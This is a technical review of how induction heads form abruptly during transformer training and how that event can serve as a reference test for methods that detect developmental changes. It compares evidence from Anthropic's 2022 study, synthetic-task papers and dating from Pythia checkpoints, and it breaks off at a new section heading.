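# Induction-head formation as a test of methods for studying how language models develop during training

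## What is an induction head, and what changes when one forms?

An induction head is a small component of a language model that continues repeated patterns. If "lamp seven" has appeared in a text and "lamp" comes up again, the induction head raises the probability that the model gives to "seven" as the next word. Transformers, the family of neural networks behind most current language models, start training without induction heads and acquire them abruptly, early on. Over the same stretch of training, they become much better at using the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, tracked this change in 34 transformers and called it a phase change; this report calls it the induction transition. Few changes inside a language model are as well understood, so it is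 a good test for any method meant to detect such changes.

### Tokens, loss, layers and heads

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The loss measures the model's prediction error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token, in units called nats. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3 nats.

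Training adjusts a model's parameters in many thousands of small steps, and researchers usually save copies of the parameters along the way. Each copy is a checkpoint, and the ordered set from one run is a checkpoint series. A checkpoint is a complete working model, so researchers can measure anything on it that they can measure on the finished model.

A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Each vector starts as a representation of the token at that position, and each layer of the model in turn reads these vectors and adds to them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes a rough division of labour within a layer: attention heads move information between positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position separately.

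An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and the softmax function turns the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the values at the same positions, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

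### How two heads continue a pattern

In the random token sequence "lamp, seven, river, cloud, lamp", the only basis for predicting what comes after the second "lamp" is what followed the first. The circuit that Olsson and colleagues describe predicts "seven" using two attention heads in different layers. The previous-token head, in the earlier layer, attends from each position to the one before it and copies the identity of the token there into the current position.

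| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds at this position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp | nothing useful, as no token comes before |
| 2 | seven | "the token before this was lamp" |
| 3 | river | "the token before this was seven" |
| 4 | cloud | "the token before this was river" |
| 5 | lamp | "the token before this was cloud" |

The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 5 its query encodes "lamp". Its keys come from the right-hand column of the table, not from the tokens in the middle column, so the query matches the key at position 2. If the comparison scores are 5 at position 2 and 1 at each of the other four positions, softmax puts 0.93 of the head's attention on position 2. The value at position 2 carries the token there, "seven". The head writes this into the residual stream at position 5 in a form that raises the logit of "seven", the raw score that the model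 converts into a probability.

This procedure does not depend on which tokens fill the two places, so the induction circuit handles pairs that never occurred in training, such as "lamp seven". A model could also lower its loss by memorising that "Harry" often precedes "Potter", but this would not help it predict unseen pairs.

An induction head cannot form in a one-layer model. An attention score depends only on the residual stream at the two positions being compared, and in the first layer each position holds just its own token. The key at "seven" is therefore the same whether "lamp" or "cloud" came before it, and no choice of parameters makes it match only after "lamp". A head in a one-layer model could attend to the earlier "lamp", but it would bring back "lamp". An earlier head has to move information between positions first. It can copy information about each token one position to the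 right, so that the key at "seven" also reflects "lamp". In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another two-head variant, in which the earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and fetches its position in the text, and the induction head then attends one position further on.

To learn what a head contributes, researchers ablate it, which means they remove its output or replace it with something uninformative and measure how the model's predictions get worse. Olsson and colleagues did this in two ways. In a full ablation, they set the head's output to zero and let every later computation change in response. In the version they mainly report, they first ran the intact model and recorded all its attention weights, then ran it again with the head's output at zero while forcing every other head to reuse the recorded weights. This second procedure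 better isolates what an induction head itself adds to the prediction, but it misses nearly all of the previous-token head's part in the circuit, because that head works by changing where the induction head attends, and the recorded weights already contain that change.

In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested how much of the behaviour the two-head account captures. In two-layer models without MLPs, he replaced each head's attention weights with an idealised version and compared the result with ablating the head. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token reversed 99% of the increase in loss caused by ablation. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to the first token of the text and to exact matches of the "lamp seven ... lamp" kind) reversed about 65%, and allowing matches on the last two tokens added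 another 10%. So even in these very small models, the two-head account describes the previous-token head almost perfectly but the induction head only in outline.

### Recognising an induction head

Researchers can trace this circuit directly through the parameters of a small model without MLPs. This is much harder in large models with MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came right after an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The tokens are random because, in ordinary text, a head might attend to an earlier word merely because that word would plausibly fit next.

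The prefix-matching score measures the first property. Olsson and colleagues repeated a block of 25 random tokens four times and put a start-of-sequence token in front. For each token, they measured how much attention a head gave to the tokens that had followed its earlier occurrences, then averaged over positions and over ten such sequences. In the toy sequence "lamp, seven, river, lamp, seven, river", a head might put 0.9 of its attention on the first "seven" from the second "lamp", 0.8 on the first "river" from the second "seven", and 0.7 on the second "lamp" from the second "river". Its score would be the average, 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.2 on the toy sequence, and a few hundredths at most on the real test, which has about a hundred positions.

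The copying score is the share of a head's upward push on the logits that goes to the attended token, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The two scores need not agree. Olsson and colleagues list three heads from a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters:

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats text literally | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Helps with translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Matches abstract patterns | 0.94 | 0.69 |

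All three count as induction heads, though the translation head barely copies by this measure. Its discoverers guess that later layers process its output further. On ordinary text it attends to the corresponding words of the same passage in another language, which its scores on random tokens do not show. A clear group of heads scores well above chance, but the scores form a continuum and the definition sets no threshold, so anyone who counts induction heads has to choose one.

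A different measure, the in-context learning score, tracks the model as a whole. Olsson and colleagues use "in-context learning" to mean the fall in a model's loss as it gets further into a text, which is broader than the common sense of picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Their score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts, so a more negative score means that context helps more. If the average loss is 2.4 nats at the 50th token and 2.0 at the 500th, the score is −0.4. They also quote this gap without its sign, as 0.4 nats of in-context learning. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th, taking the geometric mean.

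They chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily. The 50th token comes late enough for the language and type of document to be clear, the 500th comes near the end of their 512-token texts, and they report that other choices lead to the same conclusions. A weakness of the score is that it records only the difference between the two losses. Losses of 3.0 and 2.6 give the same −0.4 as losses of 2.4 and 2.0, although the second model is far better. Damaging a model can even improve its score. In the small models, ablating most of the heads that were not induction heads increased measured in-context learning, probably because a model that has become worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context. A change in this score alone is therefore ambiguous, and it is safer to read it alongside the prefix-matching scores and the loss.

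### What happens during training

Olsson and colleagues took these measurements across whole training runs. They had 200 checkpoints for each of twelve small models with one to six layers, but only 14 or 15 for each of six larger models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic trained all of these models, and none belongs to a public checkpoint series.

In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning stayed below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and remained there until training ended. For the large models, this rise came perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. The final level was similar in small and large models, which is surprising because most abilities improve with size. Part of the explanation may be that the 50th-token loss falls with both training and model size, so staying 0.4 nats below it gets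 harder.

Prefix-matching scores jumped in the same window. The heads responsible were in the last layer of the small attention-only models, and mostly in the first half of the 24- and 40-layer models. One-layer models, which cannot implement the circuit, formed no induction heads and never gained much in-context learning.

The formation of induction heads also appears as a small bump in the training loss. The loss normally falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. While induction heads are forming, it falls faster again for a while before leveling off. Olsson and colleagues found no other such departure from the usual shape during training. Even a small bump is notable because the loss averages over every kind of prediction a model makes, and most new abilities would not visibly change it.

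Individual predictions show more clearly what changed. Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on each token of the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the window. The model improved sharply on the last fragment of "The Dursleys", which recurs in the passage. It got worse at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and the model now predicted "Dursley" again. They concede that one paragraph is only an illustration. For a broader check, they measured each checkpoint's loss on one token from each of 10,000 texts. They then reduced each checkpoint's 10,000 losses to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary. The resulting points trace a path through training that turns abruptly in the same window.

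Experiments that remove the new heads or alter the architecture support the view that these heads cause the other changes in small models, though the changes happening together does not prove it. The timing of the window can also differ with other measurements or training set-ups. Olsson and colleagues set its edges from the slope of the in-context learning score, in runs that mostly shared the same data in the same order.

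### Using the event as a test

A developmental method is any procedure that uses a series of checkpoints to identify when, or where in the model, the internal structure changed. Plotting the slope of the loss is a crude example. Barez and colleagues point out that only large transitions show up in such a plot and that most transitions are not large, so a flat curve doesn't show that nothing happened. More elaborate methods examine the geometry of the loss around each checkpoint, or what information researchers can read out of the model's internal vectors. These methods are appealing because they might reveal changes that existing benchmarks and curves miss.

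Methods for studying development during training are hard to check when they detect a change that familiar measurements don't show. The method may have found something new, or it may have responded to noise or to its own settings. The induction transition can serve as a test case, much as a sample of known composition does for a new laboratory instrument, because the loss, the in-context learning score and the prefix-matching scores all locate it independently of the method being tested. A method that detects no change during the transition has missed a large one. If the method is also supposed to identify the parts of the model involved, researchers can compare its results with the list of heads that have high prefix-matching scores.

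At about 5 billion tokens in these runs, just after the transition, Anthropic's training schedule changed the weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the parameters. Olsson and colleagues saw a distinct bend at that point in a quantity they computed from the parameters of each head, and they judged it unrelated to the formation of induction heads. If a method reported the bend as new structure, that would be a false positive, and here, unlike in most of training, there is enough independent information to recognise it as one.

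## How firmly is the event established?

The induction transition can only check other methods if the event itself is not in doubt. The usual account, which Olsson and colleagues argued for in 2022, is that induction heads form abruptly and early in training in transformers with at least two layers, and that these heads are then responsible for most in-context learning. Three later papers, which share no authors with the 2022 paper, study how the heads form and strengthen the evidence for the first claim much more than for the second.

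### The 2022 case

Olsson and colleagues trained each of their 34 transformers once. Besides the twelve small and six large models described in the previous section, the set includes small models trained only on internet books and small models with a modified attention mechanism. They also ran more than 50,000 single-head ablations in the small models at successive checkpoints and scored each on 10,000 texts.

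"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" makes six arguments from these data and gives its own grade to each. The grades below are for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

| Argument | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
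| Changing the architecture moves both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Not tested |
| Some of the heads also translate or match abstract patterns | No grade | No grade | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism should improve prediction | Weak, mechanistic | No grade | No grade |
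| Large models resemble small ones on every measure | No grade | No grade | Analogy |

They grade the evidence higher for the more modest claim that the heads contribute *some* in-context learning, rating it strong for both kinds of small model and medium for large ones. But none of the evidence for large models is causal.

Induction heads form as in-context learning improves, but this timing does not establish that the heads cause the improvement. More than 75% of a model's final in-context learning forms during the window, and two sharp changes are unlikely to coincide by chance in so many models. However, they could share a cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the window might be when a model first learns to combine its layers, which would produce induction heads and other useful multi-head circuits together. The timing is also known only roughly in the large models. The token count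 doubles between checkpoints, which for most of these models fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only about one falls inside the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

A change in the training settings might also have set off the transition. The weight decay changed too late to do so, but the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues judge that this rise does not match the timing of the transition either. That is less clear because their model details place the small models' transition at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, which overlaps the rise.

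### Moving the event

To get beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads became easier to build, and then watched whether in-context learning moved too. An ordinary two-layer model needs the previous-token head for only one purpose, which is to make the key at each position reflect the token before it. Their "smeared key" models get this for free. In each head, the key *k* at position *j* becomes a mixture of two ordinary keys:

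new *k*ⱼ = σ(α) · *k*ⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) · *k*ⱼ₋₁

Here α is one extra learned parameter per head, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first token of a text keeps its own key.

Take the sequence "river, lamp, seven, cloud, lamp", and suppose that training has brought σ(α) to 0.2:

1. The key at "seven" is now 80% the key for "lamp" and 20% the key for "seven".
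2. The query at the final "lamp" looks for "lamp". It matches the key at "seven" strongly, and the keys at the two "lamp" positions only weakly, because each of those is now mostly the key of the token before it.
3. The head attends to "seven". Its value there is unchanged, so it copies "seven" into the prediction.

A single head in one layer has done what normally takes two heads in two layers. If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with such heads should go through the transition, and deeper models with them might go through it earlier. If induction heads are only one of several sources, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time.

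The results fitted the first prediction. When the keys also carried the previous token, one-layer models gained much more in-context learning than they otherwise do, and two-layer models gained it earlier. These smeared-key models followed the same training schedule as the ordinary ones, so the schedule alone can't determine when the transition happens. The one-layer result also counts against the idea that the transition is simply the moment when layers start to combine, because a one-layer model has no earlier attention layer to draw on.

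The smeared-key experiment covers a narrow range of models. Olsson and colleagues write that the change came earlier in "two-layer and larger models", but they list smeared-key models only at one and two layers. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and accept that larger models may also use other mechanisms.

### Removing the heads

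In the small models without MLPs, ablation showed that induction heads produced almost all in-context learning from the start of the transition to the end of training. This is the best evidence for the second claim. It fits what Olsson and colleagues had found by tracing a two-layer model's parameters. The only other obvious mechanism in that model was ordinary copying heads, and one-layer models gain little in-context learning from those.

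The same experiment is harder to interpret in models with MLPs, since in-context learning could come from attention heads and MLPs working together. There are no ablations for the large models. The compute required grows faster than model size, because a bigger model has more heads to remove and each run takes more compute.

Another difficulty with removing one head at a time is that other heads can cover for the missing one. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) measured how large this effect can be in a two-layer transformer without MLPs, trained on a synthetic task. Each sequence shows two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image of the same class as one of the first two. The model has to give that class's label. The labels change at random from sequence to sequence, so the model can't memorise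 them and must look back at the earlier images and labels.

All eight heads in the second layer came to behave to some degree like induction heads. Removing any one of them made almost no difference, except for the strongest, whose removal lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. But when Singh and colleagues switched off the other seven, the strongest head alone reached 98% accuracy, and those seven also reached about 98% without it. Such redundancy would make Olsson and colleagues' ablations understate what individual heads can do. This doesn't undermine their strong result in small attention-only models, but it makes single-head ablation unreliable in any model where it shows a weak effect.

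### Why the change is abrupt

Olsson and colleagues observed training but did not explain why induction heads form suddenly. Singh and colleagues looked for the cause by intervening during training. In a procedure they call clamping, they fixed some of the model's internal computations at their ideal values from the first training step and let the rest learn normally. They wanted to find the parts of the circuit that learn smoothly by themselves and produce a sudden change only in combination.

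A toy model shows how the loss can stay flat and then drop suddenly. Suppose a model succeeds only when the product of three numbers, *a* × *b* × *c*, reaches 1, and that training minimises ½(1 − *abc*)². Gradient descent then increases *a* at a rate proportional to (1 − *abc*) × *bc*. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01, because *b* and *c* are too small for increasing *a* to help much. The same is true of *b* and *c*, so all three grow slowly and the loss stays flat until they are large enough to speed up each other's growth. If *b* and *c* are instead fixed at 1, the rate starts at 0.9 and the loss falls smoothly.

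The real circuit behaved similarly when Singh and colleagues trained it with a single induction head:

| What they fixed from the start | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 training steps |
| The first-layer head's attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| Everything the previous-token head does | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 steps |
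| The copying of the label to the output | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| All the matching, so that only copying was left to learn | Smoothly, with no plateau |
| The previous-token head and the copying | Closer to a smooth curve |

They concluded that three interacting parts are probably responsible for the sudden drop: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys in the induction head, and the copying of the attended token to the output. Earlier work had mostly treated copying as the easy part. In a further experiment, adding image classes slowed the matching but not the copying, and adding labels slowed the copying but not the matching. Either change delayed the transition.

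Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar division by proof in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. Their task is also to label an item from a list of item–label pairs, but the items and labels are random vectors. Their transformer has two layers with one head each and no MLPs, and it keeps each layer's output in a separate part of the residual stream. It has 28*D*² parameters, where *D* is the vector length, or 114,688 for *D* = 64.

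They proved that training can only ever move these parameters along 19 directions, whatever the value of *D*. The proof assumes that all parameters start at zero, that every training step uses the average over all possible data, and that rotating the data leaves its distribution unchanged. Muşat and colleagues call the 19 corresponding numbers pseudo-parameters. When they trained the model with ordinary random batches, the final parameters had the predicted structure and three pseudo-parameters stood out:

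- α₃ makes each label attend to the item just before it, which is the previous-token head's job.
- β₂ makes the final item attend to the label that has retrieved the same item.
- γ₃ sends the retrieved label to the output.

With the other sixteen numbers held at zero, the induction head formed in much the same way and slightly sooner, so three numbers are enough for it to form in this setting.

Muşat and colleagues also proved the order in which the three emerge, under stricter assumptions that include orthogonal inputs and a question that always concerns the last pair in the list. Copying to the output emerges first, after a time proportional to the number of pairs *N*. It can start early because even an untrained attention layer returns an average of everything in the context, which includes the right label. Matching comes next and the previous-token head last, both after times that grow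 with *N*². The loss therefore drops after changes are already under way, so a developmental method that indicated a change slightly before the drop would not necessarily be wrong.

The two synthetic studies agree closely, but they are not fully independent of each other or of earlier work. Both use two-layer models without MLPs, and both tasks come from the same line of research on learning labels from a few examples. Muşat and colleagues note that their three parameters match those in an earlier model of induction heads by Gautam Reddy. More importantly, both tasks require an induction head or a very similar circuit. The studies therefore show how and why such a circuit can form suddenly, but they can't show that ordinary text leads a model to form one.

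### Predicting the date in natural text

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied the question in models trained on ordinary language. They trained GPT-2-architecture models with 2 to 24 layers and 50 million to 350 million parameters, each on a billion tokens of English web text. They also measured six models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI's Pythia family, the only public family they found with early enough checkpoints. The first OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, have checkpoints only every 1,000 steps. The earliest comes after about 4 billion tokens, when the transition has probably passed.

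At each checkpoint they took the highest prefix-matching score of any head. They then fitted three straight segments to the resulting curve, for the flat start, the steep rise and the levelling off, and used the first bend as the date of emergence. Across 35 models, two training settings were enough to predict it. One is the batch size *B*, the number of texts in each update of the parameters, and the other is the context size *C*, the number of tokens in each text:

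number of updates = *T* / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

*T* is a constant, e^13.26, or about 574,000. Multiplying both sides by *B* × *C*, the number of tokens per update, gives the date in tokens as *T* × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38. Some values worked out from the formula:

| Model | Batch size | Context size | Predicted updates | Predicted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 type, small batch | 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
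| GPT-2 type, large batch | 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |
| Pythia, any size | 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

With larger batches, induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens. Model size had no detectable effect on when they formed. Retraining six of the configurations from two other random starting points gave very similar formation times.

The correlation between predicted and observed formation dates, measured in tokens, is 0.986. This somewhat overstates how well the formula works, because the predicted and observed token counts both contain the factor *B* × *C*, which varies enormously between runs. A stricter test fits the formula on 28 of the models and predicts the other seven. In most versions of this test, the formula accounted for 80–90% of the variation in the held-out models. Even this result is slightly generous, because the six Pythia models all share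 one batch size and one context size, so they test whether model size matters but provide little evidence about the two exponents.

The formula also predicts the original runs poorly. The small Anthropic models processed about a million tokens per update in contexts of 8,192 tokens, which implies a batch size of about 128. With these values, the formula places the transition at about 370 million tokens, but Olsson and colleagues saw it at one to several billion. The discrepancy may arise because their contexts were four times longer than any in the fit, their learning rate took 1.5 billion tokens to reach its full value, and they defined the window differently. The formula is therefore best read as a description of how the timing of the transition changes with batch and context size under one training recipe. Within that recipe, the timing changes predictably, which could serve as a control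 when testing detection methods.

How often the text repeats itself affects whether the heads form and how strong they get, but apparently not when. When Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of texts containing a repeated pair of tokens, the steepness of the rise changed and its starting point did not shift significantly. In a second experiment they generated artificial text from the pair statistics of real English and controlled two quantities. Frequency is how often a token reappears after having been followed by some other token, as when "lamp" recurs after "lamp seven". Reliability is how often "seven" then follows again. Across 60 models, the dividing line was roughly

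reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

Above the line, the fitted model predicts a best prefix-matching score of more than 0.5. If 10% of tokens are recurrences of this kind, "seven" has to follow again about 37% of the time to reach the line. If only 1% are, it has to follow about 89% of the time. The boundary is not sharp, and some heads formed a little below it. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency, as one would expect for a head that is useful only when earlier text predicts what comes next.

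The studies disagree about context length. Muşat and colleagues proved that induction heads form later with longer contexts, while Aoyama and colleagues found that they form after fewer updates. The likely reason is that longer natural texts contain more tokens and more repetitions, which help the model learn. In the synthetic task, extra pairs are only distractors. Conclusions about timing therefore do not carry over from synthetic tasks to language models, even where the circuit is the same.

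### What the groups shared

| Study | Models | Data | Sign of an induction head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Their own, 1 to 40 layers | Web text, books and code | Prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens |
| Singh and colleagues | Their own, 2 layers, no MLPs | Images with random labels | Attention to the correct label minus attention to the wrong one |
| Muşat and colleagues | Their own, 2 layers, no MLPs, simplified | Random vectors in pairs | Three pseudo-parameters above ½ |
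| Aoyama and colleagues | Their own, 2 to 24 layers, and six public Pythia models | English web text for their own models | Prefix-matching score |

For natural language, the independent confirmation comes from Aoyama and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). They used different training data, a different architecture and different schedules from the 2022 work, and they included models that neither group had trained. Their prefix-matching score is essentially the 2022 one, so if it does not correctly identify induction heads, both studies would be affected. They also tested whether the whole model could complete repeated random sequences. This ability rose abruptly at about the same time as the score, with accuracy lagging slightly behind. The two synthetic studies used different signs of an induction head and found the same circuit.

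It is therefore well established that transformers with two or more layers abruptly form heads that continue repeated patterns when trained on ordinary text, provided some conditions hold. In the runs by Aoyama and colleagues, no such heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, or when too few texts contained repetitions. The heads also formed more gradually with shorter contexts. But for language models with contexts of hundreds of tokens or more, the formation of these heads is about as firmly established as anything known about how such models develop.

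The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning is well established only for small models without MLPs. Aoyama and colleagues did not test it, since they neither ablated heads nor tracked the in-context learning score. For large models, the evidence still dates from 2022. It shows, at coarse time resolution, that induction heads form at about the same time as in-context learning improves, and the rest of the argument is an analogy with small models. Olsson and colleagues point out that larger models have room for other multi-head circuits, which could form in the same period and contribute more. They also consider the claim better supported at the transition than at the end of training, because the mechanism could change while the score stays flat. Later work also attributes learning tasks from examples in the prompt to a different set of heads.

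## What date should a method be scored against?

Scoring a developmental method on the induction transition requires a reference date, which is the training step or range of steps at which independent measurements place the transition. If a method reports a change at step 700 of a Pythia run, it looks wrong against a reference date of step 2,000 but right against a range of steps 512 to 1,000. Choosing the date is hard because different measurements give different dates and the public checkpoints are sparse around the transition.

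Some of the differences are small, such as the slight lag Aoyama and colleagues saw between the prefix-matching score and the ability to complete repeated sequences. The gap is much larger between copying and few-shot accuracy, which is the share of questions a model answers correctly when its prompt includes a few worked examples.

### Copying and learning from examples

Few-shot accuracy depends mainly on a different kind of head. If a prompt lists countries with their capitals and ends with "Egypt", some attention heads produce an output that encodes the task "give the capital". The sum of these outputs is called a function vector. Inserting it into a model usually makes the model perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) used an existing method to find these heads. They shuffled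 the examples' answers so that they no longer showed the task, replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how much more strongly the model then favoured the right answer.

One study tracked the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads through eight checkpoints of seven public Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. Their scores rose sharply and then levelled off or slightly declined. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared and kept improving throughout training, so the improvement has no end date, and eight checkpoints can date its start only approximately.

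Yin and Steinhardt also ablated heads in twelve finished models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Because induction heads and function-vector heads resemble each other, they removed each kind while sparing the strongest heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did, while removing function-vector heads hurt it a lot. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads hurt the in-context learning score more than removing function-vector heads did, although this difference shrank with model size. The score and few-shot accuracy therefore depend on different heads.

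Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and they never saw the reverse. They suggest that induction, the simpler mechanism, may help function-vector heads form. We can't tell from observing ordinary training runs whether few-shot learning needs the induction transition, because both are always present.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, intervened in training to separate them. Their training regime, Hapax, excludes a token from the loss whenever that token and the one before it have already appeared as a pair in the same text. In "lamp, seven, river, lamp, seven", the second "seven" doesn't count toward the loss, but the model still reads it. This excluded 31.7% of tokens. They trained a one-billion-parameter model this way for 19,900 steps, along with an ordinary model, using Pythia's data and settings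 for both.

At step 5,000, the ordinary model completed 93.7% of repeated random sequences correctly and the Hapax model 13.3%. A third model, which ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random, reached 93.5%, so the Hapax model's weaker copying came from which tokens it ignored, not how many. Twelve of the ordinary model's 128 heads exceeded a prefix-matching score of 0.8 at some point, and their scores rose suddenly early in training and later declined. Only one head in the Hapax model exceeded 0.8, and it emerged gradually, over about 1,800 steps.

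Few-shot learning largely survived. Şahin and colleagues tested 34 tasks whose answers the model has to produce itself, such as naming a capital or translating a word:

| Average accuracy on the 34 tasks | Ordinary model | Hapax model | Hapax with stricter masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% | 10.9% |
| Prompts whose examples never contain the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% | 12.8% |

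The ordinary model lost accuracy when the examples no longer contained the right answer, which suggests that it had partly relied on copying answers from the prompt. On those prompts, the two main models also began to learn the tasks at similar points in training. The stricter version, which also ignored pairs that resembled earlier ones, did worse. It ignored 52.5% of tokens, so it may have lost useful training signal. Accuracy was low in all three models, and the main comparison uses one run per condition, though two further runs showed similar trends.

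The in-context learning score improved suddenly in the ordinary model and got worse over training in the Hapax model. When Şahin and colleagues recomputed the score only at positions where copying could not supply the answer, the ordinary model's sudden improvement disappeared and its curve was statistically indistinguishable from the Hapax model's. The jump in the usual score therefore mostly reflects copying. This helps in dating the induction transition, because the usual score and the prefix-matching scores respond to the same event. Few-shot accuracy also responds to something else, so a method that detects a change at step 16,000 may have found function-vector heads.

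### What Pythia's checkpoints can resolve

Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints: step 0, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousandth step up to 143,000. Every step processes 2,097,152 tokens, so the checkpoints around the transition fall as follows:

| Step | Tokens seen |
|---|---|
| 256 | 0.54 billion |
| 512 | 1.07 billion |
| 1,000 | 2.10 billion |
| 2,000 | 4.19 billion |
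| 3,000 | 6.29 billion |

Olsson and colleagues' window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens corresponds to steps 1,192 to 2,384, and the only public checkpoint in that range is step 2,000. A method that looks for a peak or a bend would have one measurement inside that window and would have to infer the shape of the change from the checkpoints on either side.

The window is also probably too late for Pythia. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) measured induction heads in Pythia 1B and two other public models of similar size. Each test sequence contains a random pair of tokens, some filler, and then the first token of the pair again. A head's selectivity is its attention to the second token of the pair, divided by its average attention elsewhere. Xu counts a head as an induction head when its selectivity reaches 50, which in a 256-token sequence means that roughly a sixth of its attention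 goes to that second token.

By this standard, Xu dates the induction heads of Pythia 1B to about 6 billion tokens. But the checkpoints in that part of the study jump from step 512 to step 3,000, so 6 billion is the first point Xu checked after 1.07 billion. A separate check of the noise level in the same paper includes step 1,000, where the most selective head already reached 125 and the highest value for a randomly chosen target was 7. So the first induction head in Pythia 1B passed the threshold between steps 512 and 1,000, or between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, before the Anthropic window opens.

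Xu's list of checkpoints also understates two early token counts, giving 8.4 million for step 8 and 67 million for step 64. At 2,097,152 tokens per step, the correct figures are 16.8 million and 134 million. The paper also reports that one of the three induction heads in the finished Pythia 1B had passed the threshold by 0.5 billion tokens. This conflicts with the paper's own formation date, and the head that ends up strongest had a selectivity of only 0.2 then. Neither error changes the bracket of steps 512 to 1,000.

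Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tested Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One of their tasks, completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, relies partly on induction heads. For each model they plotted the first relevant induction head to emerge. In most sizes it emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, which points to step 1,000 or 2,000 on Pythia's schedule, and the model could do the task immediately afterwards. Tigges and colleagues describe this as replicating Olsson and colleagues' result. The match is rough, because the Pythia dates fall at or just before the start of Olsson and colleagues' window.

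| Sign of the event | Date in Pythia | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best prefix-matching score starts to rise | About step 390, from a fitted formula | Aoyama and colleagues |
| First head passes a selectivity of 50 (1B model) | After step 512 and by step 1,000 | Xu |
| Strongest induction heads emerge | Around step 1,000 | Yin and Steinhardt |
| Earliest induction head used in the year task | Soon after 2 billion tokens, in most sizes | Tigges and colleagues |
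| Few-shot accuracy starts to rise | Around step 1,000 | Yin and Steinhardt |
| Function-vector heads emerge | Around step 16,000 | Yin and Steinhardt |

The first four dates agree better than they seem to. The formula gives the start of the rise, and the other three dates mark when a head is clearly working. In between, at step 512, the head that later became the strongest in Pythia 1B had a selectivity of 3.9, above chance but far below the threshold.

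Other things change in Pythia at about this time. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measures when models come to prefer correct word forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book". In Pythia this preference starts to develop before 100 million tokens and levels off between 1 and 10 billion. In Pythia 1B, attention sinks, which are heads that direct most of their attention to the first token, begin to spread between steps 512 and 3,000. A method that reports a change at step 1,000 without saying where in the model it occurred might have detected any of these changes. Agreement on the date alone is therefore weaker evidence than agreement on both the date and the heads.

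### The early heads and the final heads

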